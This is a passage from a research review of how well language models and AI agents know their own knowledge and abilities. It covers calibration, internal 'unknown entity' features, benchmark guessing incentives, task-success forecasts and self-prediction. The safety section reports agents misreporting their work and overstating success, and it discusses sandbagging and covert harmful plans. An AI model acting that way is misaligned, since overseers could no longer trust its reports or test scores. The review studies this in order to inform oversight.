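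A language model learns to put its confidence into words from people's writing about their own confidence and from whatever post-training rewarded, so the number it states need not match its token probabilities. Models' explanations of how they work can also differ from what they actually compute. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a Claude model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted concepts in models' activity and found that their reports sometimes depended on these internal states, but unreliably. Inaccurate stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that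 a model has no better internal signal.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers have found a signal inside language models that distinguishes things a model knows about from things it doesn't, and have traced part of what it does. The signal consists of features, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only for known items and another almost only for unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

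The researchers then changed the strength of these features to see whether the model used them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it also caused a refusal to a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The researchers had found both features in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions, so post-training seems to have used an existing signal.

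*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces the features that affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers a question. The model refuses by default because the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant is enough to activate "can't answer" features. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which reinforce them. If the name is familiar, it also activates "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups, so when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model replies "Basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress either group, so the model apologises and says it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a sport for Batkin, in some cases chess.

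The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The model could not name any of his papers, but his name activated the "known answer" features weakly, which was enough to suppress the refusal. Once it started answering, it produced the most plausible title. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

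These results count against the view that current AI systems have no self-model at all. Gemma 2 has an internal signal that separates what it can recall from what it cannot, and the chat model uses this signal to decline questions. Amiri Golilarz and colleagues were therefore wrong, at least for questions of fact, to write that modern networks do not internally signal uncertainty.

This self-model is limited, though. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects awareness of what the model knows or a plausible guess based on how familiar a name is. The Karpathy error favours the guess, since a model can recognise a person without knowing the answer to a question about him. Most models learn from similar text and recognise the same names, so the circuit is also consistent with models knowing about AI systems in general but little about themselves. Ferrando and colleagues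 warn that the mechanism may be specific to recalling facts, and neither study provides evidence on whether a model can predict that it will fail at a long task.

The account of the circuit is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to make large changes to the features to see an effect. Under their account, strengthening the "unknown name" features should have made the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, but it did not.

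### Why models guess anyway

A model can have a signal of doubt and still guess instead of answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that the usual way of grading models then rewards them for guessing.

Their argument about pretraining starts from the observation that a model which produced only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. If it cannot tell them apart, it must sometimes produce false ones. They prove that

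$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's answers that are false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the error rate we would get by using the model's probabilities to classify answers from an even mix of valid and false ones. $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and false answers to question $c$. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, is a calibration error, which pretraining pushes towards zero.

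Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid all error by always saying "I don't know", but it would then be a badly calibrated model of its training text. Even a base model with accurate probabilities should therefore produce confident falsehoods.

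Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing therefore never lowers the model's expected score, and raises it whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading. Developers who want their models to rank highly therefore have a reason to train them to always guess.

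A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, an answer is worth giving only when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

The break-even confidence is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula puts the break-even for 2 points at 67%.) Kalai and colleagues propose stating this threshold in each question, so that the best policy is always to answer only when confidence exceeds the stated threshold. Such a test would also show whether a model can act on its confidence, because a model with a usable estimate should decline more questions as the threshold rises.

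The argument shows what a good test-taker would do, but it is not experimental evidence that benchmarks caused the guessing. Developers also try to discourage guessing. According to Google's report on Gemma 2, the training data included examples of refusal to reduce made-up answers. Still, the argument about incentives gives a concrete reason for AISI's caution that training may reward confident claims.

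### How often models answer without knowing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that penalises errors. It was developed by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and contains factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

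More knowledgeable models do not necessarily guess less. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed the same. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a similar change in Claude Opus 5, which answered more often when uncertain and had a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from its predecessor.

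By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. At its highest setting it got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, or roughly 57% of those it did not get right. These results are hard to compare with the September figures because the questions changed. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

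One leading developer's models nearly always avoid giving a wrong answer when they lack the right one, while another's best model gives one more than half the time. Such a large difference between similar systems suggests that training decides much of it. It is harder to say which model can better tell which questions it can answer, because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, ranks third by that measure. The top three net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64, so the two Gemini models cannot have got more than about 66% right. They may have lacked the other answers or declined questions that they could have answered. The published rates don't show which, and finding out would require making the models guess on the questions they declined.

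### Knowing what one knew at a given date

A benchmark from November 2026 tests this with dated facts. People who test a model's financial forecasts on past events need to be sure that it has not already learned the outcomes, and some ask the model whether it has. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the reply can be trusted, using 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026 about economic statistics, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Each model was first asked to choose the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed every value twice, once as something the model knew ("I know this value") and once as its best guess ("I do not know this value").

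The measure of knowledge excludes numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time on the remaining 1,340 facts.

| Model | Right answers | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
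| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, knew far more than it claimed. It claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts but about 45% of the 1,340 used to measure knowledge, so the gap is a little smaller than the 38% suggests. It said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then guessed $55.51, which was exactly right. The two small Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made the opposite mistake and claimed to know about 70% of the facts while doing little better than chance.

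Every model was right more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it didn't. The dates of the facts could explain some of this difference, since anyone can guess that models know less about recent months. Qian and colleagues therefore compared facts from the same period. In that comparison, GPT-5's advantage on the facts it claimed to know fell from 34 points to 18, while GPT-4o's was 39. Qwen3-8B was the only model whose remaining difference was small enough to be chance.

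GPT-5's underconfidence is partly a matter of what "know" means. Someone who can pick the right share price from a list six times in ten may truthfully say that she does not know it, and a model might recognise a figure it could not have produced unprompted. GPT-5 seems to apply a strict standard, which it meets 95% of the time. Even so, among facts from before its training ended, it was right about 75% of those it said it did not know.

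The wording of the question changed GPT-5's claims to know the outcome much more than it changed its accuracy. When the researchers asked it to predict each value, it claimed to know the outcome already in 39% of cases. When they also told it to answer as if it were the end of the month before, this fell to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The model may have been following the instruction, since a model playing someone in 2006 should deny knowing what happened next. So a denial under such an instruction cannot show that the model lacks the knowledge.

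In some cases, the models were better at identifying when their knowledge ends. GPT-5's accuracy dropped for facts from the third quarter of 2024. It stopped claiming to know facts from the same quarter, and OpenAI gives September 2024 as the end of its training data. It denied knowing nearly all of the 231 later facts. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for facts after the second quarter of 2021, but the model kept claiming to know facts up to early 2023, closer to Meta's official cutoff of December 2023. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they treat as their cutoff, even if their actual knowledge ends earlier. GPT-5 may therefore be right about its limit because it learned the correct date, and not because it can detect where its knowledge ends.

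## Can AI agents predict whether they will succeed at a task?

AI agents overestimate how likely they are to succeed on most of the tasks researchers have tried, although they can usually tell somewhat better than chance which tasks they will complete. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies of programming, by Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) and Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026). Later studies have tested newer models and other kinds of work.

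### Estimates before starting

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short programming problems in Python. They showed each problem to models from three families (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude) and asked each model how likely it was to solve the problem in one attempt. Separately, they had the model try to solve it. They also warned the models that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake".

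Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most gave higher estimates to the problems they could solve than to those they could not. More capable Llama and GPT models did not make better estimates than less capable ones. Overconfidence did fall with each more capable Claude model, and the more capable Claude models also seemed better at distinguishing problems they could solve from those they could not. Most Claude models were still worse at making this distinction than several Llama and GPT models.

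### Learning to turn work down

The second experiment used the contracts described earlier, which paid a model $1 for a working program and cost it $1 for a faulty one. Barkan and colleagues drew the problems from 271 that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable problems once. The next contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable regardless of the earlier ones, and a model that accepted every contract would break even on average.

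Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they gained experience, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model.

These gains came mostly from accepting fewer contracts. Being selective pays even when a model is only modestly good at predicting which contracts it can complete. Suppose a model earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, and it can complete 70% of the contracts it rates in the top half and 30% of the rest. It earns nothing on average by accepting them all. If it accepts only the top half, it earns 20 cents per contract offered, compared with 50 cents for a model that predicts perfectly.

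No model lost its overconfidence entirely. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted success on more than half of the contracts. Some could nevertheless decline half of them because they were risk-averse. To measure this, Barkan and colleagues grouped a model's decisions by its earnings so far, $w$, and found the confidence threshold $p_T$ that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all the decisions. A rational agent whose confidence is exactly at the threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

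$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u(w)$ is the value that the model's choices imply for having earned $w$ dollars. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ makes it possible to work out the other values one at a time. If the threshold is 75%, for example, losing a dollar matters three times as much as gaining one. For every model, the implied value rose with earnings, as it should for a rational decision-maker, and losses mattered more than gains. A modest fall in confidence could therefore push many contracts below the threshold.

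This is the basis for the finding that the models decided roughly rationally but started from inflated estimates. The stated probabilities also predict what a model does, but this is only limited evidence that they are meaningful, because each model had to state its probability and its decision in the same short reply. A model that has just written "40%" may decline simply to be consistent. The contracts also cannot show whether a model knows anything specific to its own abilities, because every problem could be solved by either all the models or none of them.

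### Confidence during a long task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of the 500 faults in real software projects that make up SWE-bench Verified. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, where a tool call is one command or piece of code that the agent runs. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

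All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they learned more about their tasks, although the researchers had expected these estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, but they ended up worse at this than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, then the gap narrowed as their confidence on the others kept slowly rising. Several of these models recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on the work they had submitted.

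Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after their first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others, although Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage realistic estimates and changes of course.

### Judging finished work

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent attempt a programming task while other agents, acting as judges, estimated its chance of success. All the agents ran on the same model. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. One judge saw only the task and the existing code. Others saw the work when it was a quarter, half or three-quarters done, and another saw the finished patch (the first agent's proposed changes). The judges could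 read files but could not run the code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

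When given the finished patch, all three models estimated the chance of success at more than twice the true rate. Large overestimates were more common than large underestimates. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

The judges lost confidence when they looked at unfinished work. Claude's average estimate was 58% when the work was a quarter done and 17% when it was three-quarters done, which is below its actual success rate. This doubt was of little use because it affected successes and failures about equally. By contrast, Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude models grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models, and they also measured confidence from different points of view. Barkan and colleagues had agents report on their own progress, whereas Kaddour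 and colleagues asked an observer to look for signs of confusion. A model's average confidence in the middle of a task may depend as much on how it is asked as on the task.

Kaddour and colleagues then told the judges to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points. One failed patch was meant to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary judge saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. A judge looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

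Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs seems to have lowered its estimates across the board rather than helped it find real faults, since they fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. Platt scaling, the method behind the rescaling described earlier, corrected the model's overestimates better. It passes every estimate through the same S-shaped curve, using two constants chosen to fit known results. This reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction. One curve was enough because the estimates were too high almost everywhere, but it did not improve their poor discrimination between successful and failed tasks.

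For the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude). This may be because the judges found real faults, but differences of this size could also be due to chance.

The same caution applies to comparing judgements before and after the work. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). Gemini's figures are based on only 22 successes. The study provides strong evidence that these models were overconfident on these tasks, but only weak evidence that seeing the finished work makes discrimination worse, mainly because all three models showed a drop. Calibration did not worsen in all three, since Gemini's estimates were closer to the truth after the work than before it.

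### Why seeing the work might not help

Seeing a finished patch can make a judge's estimate less accurate, even though the judge has more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task difficult. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, a judge gave a 45% chance of success because an agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. Another judge, who saw the finished patch, found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

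*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a different explanation for agents' overconfidence: an agent that has already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it. That might explain the rising confidence of the Claude agents on SWE-bench Verified, but it does not fit Kaddour and colleagues' judges so well, because they had not done the work they were judging. Favouritism towards their own work does not explain the results either. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and both models were overconfident about both sets.

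Models also seem to judge work by its surface. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 records of agents handling simulated customer-service requests. When language models tried to identify cases where an agent falsely claimed success, no tested setup exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. The models relied on confident closing language. A simple program that weighed the words in each record reached 0.83, so the records contained useful evidence that the models missed.

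Evidence from outside the text may help more. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding some bread, eating it and lying down. After each action, the agent received a new image and a description of the objects in view. The simulator sometimes made an action fail or made the agent drop something. Before, during and after each task, the agent listed the requirements it expected to meet or had met, and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right.

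All eight models judged their success more accurately after the work than before it. They first predicted near-complete success, then lowered their forecasts as things went wrong. Kaddour and colleagues' results hint at the opposite pattern. The likely reason for the difference is that these agents could see what their actions had done, while the judges of patches could only read code. The household agents still overestimated their success. One dropped its bread and inferred from its empty hand that it had eaten it, although the bread was in view on the floor. The models' confidence also did not always become better at separating successes from failures. Between the first forecast and the final review, its AUROC rose for five models and fell for three.

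### Comparison with people

People are often overconfident too. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their programming tasks, which would have been expensive to collect, but they cite two comparisons on shorter questions. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025), Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and models how confident they were before and after answering trivia questions and interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models' estimates were usually at least as accurate as people's, and the models' discrimination was similar to what Barkan and colleagues measured on programming problems.

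The other comparison, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), by Chenjun Xu and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions and found that models' confidence varies less with task difficulty than people's does. In both studies, many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

If agents' forecasts respond only weakly to difficulty, that would explain much of what happens on programming tasks. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their success on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which is related to the set Kaddour and colleagues used but easier. Three of the models appear in both studies, although one study used the Codex version of GPT-5.2 and the other used the general version.

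| Model | Estimate, harder tasks | Actual, harder tasks | Estimate, easier tasks | Actual, easier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70% | 35% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 93% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 77% | 81% |

Actual success was 46 to 59 points higher on the easier tasks. The models' estimates differed by at most 13 points between the two sets, and only Claude's were higher on the easier tasks. GPT-5.2's estimates were nearly the same for both sets, so they were too high for the harder tasks and too low for the easier ones. The two studies used different instructions and different software around the models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that overconfidence may depend on the tasks as well as the model.

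Agents also seem to give similar time estimates for different tasks. They mostly overestimate how long their work will take, according to *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), whereas people tend to underestimate, a tendency psychologists call the planning fallacy. In one of the paper's early experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to recreate existing programs. Both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the tasks, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average.

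### Results from newer models

Studies of models released since mid-2026 also mostly find that models overestimate their chances of success but have some ability to rank tasks. Yang and colleagues tested eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on household tasks. All were generally overconfident, and their forecasts before starting had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87. These are higher than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured, but the household tasks ranged from waving a hand to completing several errands in order, which makes the difficult ones easy to spot.

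In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On the harder set, all three models' success rates fell by more than their estimates did. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by predicting its average success rate, 73%, every time. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

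The widest gap between predicted and actual success comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, or 10%.

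The model's ranking of the problems was still useful. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70, for an AUROC of 0.71. Choosing the problems itself probably widened the gap between its predicted and actual success rates. A model that picks the most promising-looking problems also picks those whose difficulty it has underestimated most, so its estimates might be less inflated for problems someone else chose.

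Claude Opus 5 appears to be an exception, but it may be better at the work without being much better at judging it. In another of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early experiments, agents recreated a program and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving itself scores in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Opus 5 mostly rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points, but its work passed about 97% of the tests on average, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. On one program where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did badly, each guessed about 70, but one scored 7 and the other 14.5.

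Recognising hard tasks can inflate an agent's AUROC, just as recognising hard questions can inflate a model's. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a predictor with a good score may still be unable to distinguish successful and failed attempts at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the two abilities separately in small Qwen2.5 agents playing a text game about household chores. In the first steps, the smaller agent's confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.83. At the very start of a task, its confidence separated attempts that would succeed from those that would fail at the same task with an AUROC of only 0.53.

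That second result is not a serious failing, because an agent cannot know at the start which of its later choices will go wrong. It matters more that the agent learned little about its chances as it worked. Across all steps, its confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones at the same task with an AUROC of 0.65, while counting the steps taken gave 0.75.

Some of the missing information may exist inside the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) trained simple classifiers to predict success from the internal activity of three small open models as they worked on short programming tasks. In all nine combinations of model and task type, a classifier distinguished successes from failures better than methods based on the probabilities of the words the model wrote. The best classifiers had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.84. All the classifiers needed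 records of past successes and failures, and they too may partly be detecting which tasks are hard, but the results suggest that an agent's words are a poor guide to what can be learned from its internal activity.

### Consequences for safety

Companies increasingly give agents work that nobody has time to check in full, and asking the agent, or a second copy of it, to review the result is an easy substitute. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-assessment is too unreliable for this and that people should continue to oversee important decisions. They do not think telling the models to find bugs can replace that oversight, since all three models were still overconfident when told to do so. Asking several models does not solve the problem either. Before the work began, their three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were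 correct.

Agents can also misreport the work they have done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), from Tara Research, tested agents running on twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agents left at least one file unread, and in 80% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed about 1.8 times as many planted faults as those that had read everything. An agent can usually check which files it has opened, so better estimates of its own ability would not necessarily prevent such misreporting.

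Users see similar errors in practice. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 claims that users disputed and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. The sample includes only claims that users caught, so it doesn't measure how often agents make false ones.

Poor self-knowledge also limits the harm an agent can do. Barkan and colleagues point out that some harmful plans, whether from a person misusing the agent or from the agent's own goals, depend on acting only when success is likely, because a failed attempt may lead to discovery. An overconfident agent will make more failed attempts. Overconfidence would also interfere with sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on a test. Suppose a model tries to score 50% and estimates that it can answer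 every question correctly. It tries to answer half of them correctly and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If its true accuracy is only 70%, it scores 35%, and a result so far below expectations might attract attention.

This protection may not last. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly in future models, and some of the models they tested already made better decisions after a few failures. A person misusing an agent could also improve its estimates by giving it information about its past performance. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed models a summary of their past results, including their success rate and average confidence, the average calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. Such a summary would help both honest and dishonest users decide which work to delegate.

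## When a model describes its abilities, is it describing itself or AI in general?

When a language model describes how it would behave, it mostly describes how AI systems in general behave. The main evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar, who compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour, then asked the models the same questions about AI agents in general. Their tests cover both ability and conduct, such as lying under pressure. The evidence is stronger for conduct because models differ much more in how they behave than in which subjects are hard for them.

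### Asking about "you" and about AI agents

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each larger model with and without reasoning and counted each setting as a separate model, which made twelve in all.

The researchers used nine evaluations. One measured demographic bias in decisions about matters such as loans and parole. Four measured how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points, lies under pressure, or uses a forbidden tool. Two had the model work for an airline and measured how often it broke company policy and how often it transferred the customer to a person. Another used scenarios that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. The ninth, called Capability, measured accuracy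 in academic subjects.

Each evaluation has several conditions, and the model predicts a rate for each one. In the evaluation where a user objects to the model's answers, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons correct answers in that subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 means their patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Like AUROC, the score is not lowered by optimism that is the same across all conditions.

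| Prediction | All evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The model about itself, shown its results under other conditions | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| Another model (Claude Sonnet 4), shown the same results | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact questions | +0.24 | +0.43 |
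| The model about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | +0.35 | +0.62 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were nearly useless. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give up a right answer 0% of the time in every subject, and it predicted the same for capable AI assistants in general. Seeing the exact questions improved the models' predictions, but about as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. The difference between the two results, +0.24 and +0.28, is small enough to be chance.

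Blandfort and Pawar found that the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison favours the other models, because averaging removes some of the random error in their answers. In a fairer test without averaging, a model's answers had a correlation of +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, so they described it hardly better than they described the others.

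Models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a model's behaviour from that model's record better than the model itself did.

These failures would mean little if all models behaved alike. To estimate how much of a model's behaviour was individual, Blandfort and Pawar calculated

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

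where $r_{\mathrm{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. The result was about 97% at the high end, for the airline evaluations. There was plenty for a model to know about itself there, yet plain predictions of policy violations had a correlation of +0.01. The airline evaluations are also the noisiest, with only seven conditions to predict, and even the models that saw the exact task saw only how the conversation opened.

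Asking about "you" did change the predicted rates. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On Capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they had planned. Still, it suggests that a model's "I would not do that" deserves less trust than its answer about AI agents in general.

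The larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the larger models' plain self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models' (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is possible. When the larger models predicted better, they also predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

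### Predicting strengths across academic subjects

Capability is the only one of the nine evaluations that measures competence. Blandfort and Pawar gave each model 20 questions in each of 57 subjects and scored its predictions on 23 of those subjects. The average of other models' results predicted a model's own results with a correlation of +0.83. Twenty questions give a rough measure of accuracy (a model that is right 80% of the time would typically be off by about 9 points), so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation well below 1. If the highest achievable correlation were 0.85, for example, a correlation of 0.83 would leave about 5% of the reliable variation unexplained, close to the researchers' estimate of 4%. Because so little variation is left to explain, the small gap between +0.43 and +0.40 is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

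The models did not have a good general account of what AI systems find hard. When they made predictions from a description, the correlations were only +0.06 for themselves and +0.10 for AI agents in general. Other models' results show that much better predictions were possible. Part of the difficulty may be estimating accuracy as a number, since models reached +0.29 when they only had to compare two subjects.

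When the models were given the questions, the correlation for their own accuracy rose from +0.06 to +0.43. This fits the view that models have useful signals about individual questions but no accurate overall picture of their limits. The evidence is weak, though, because a model can identify a hard question without any information about its own abilities.

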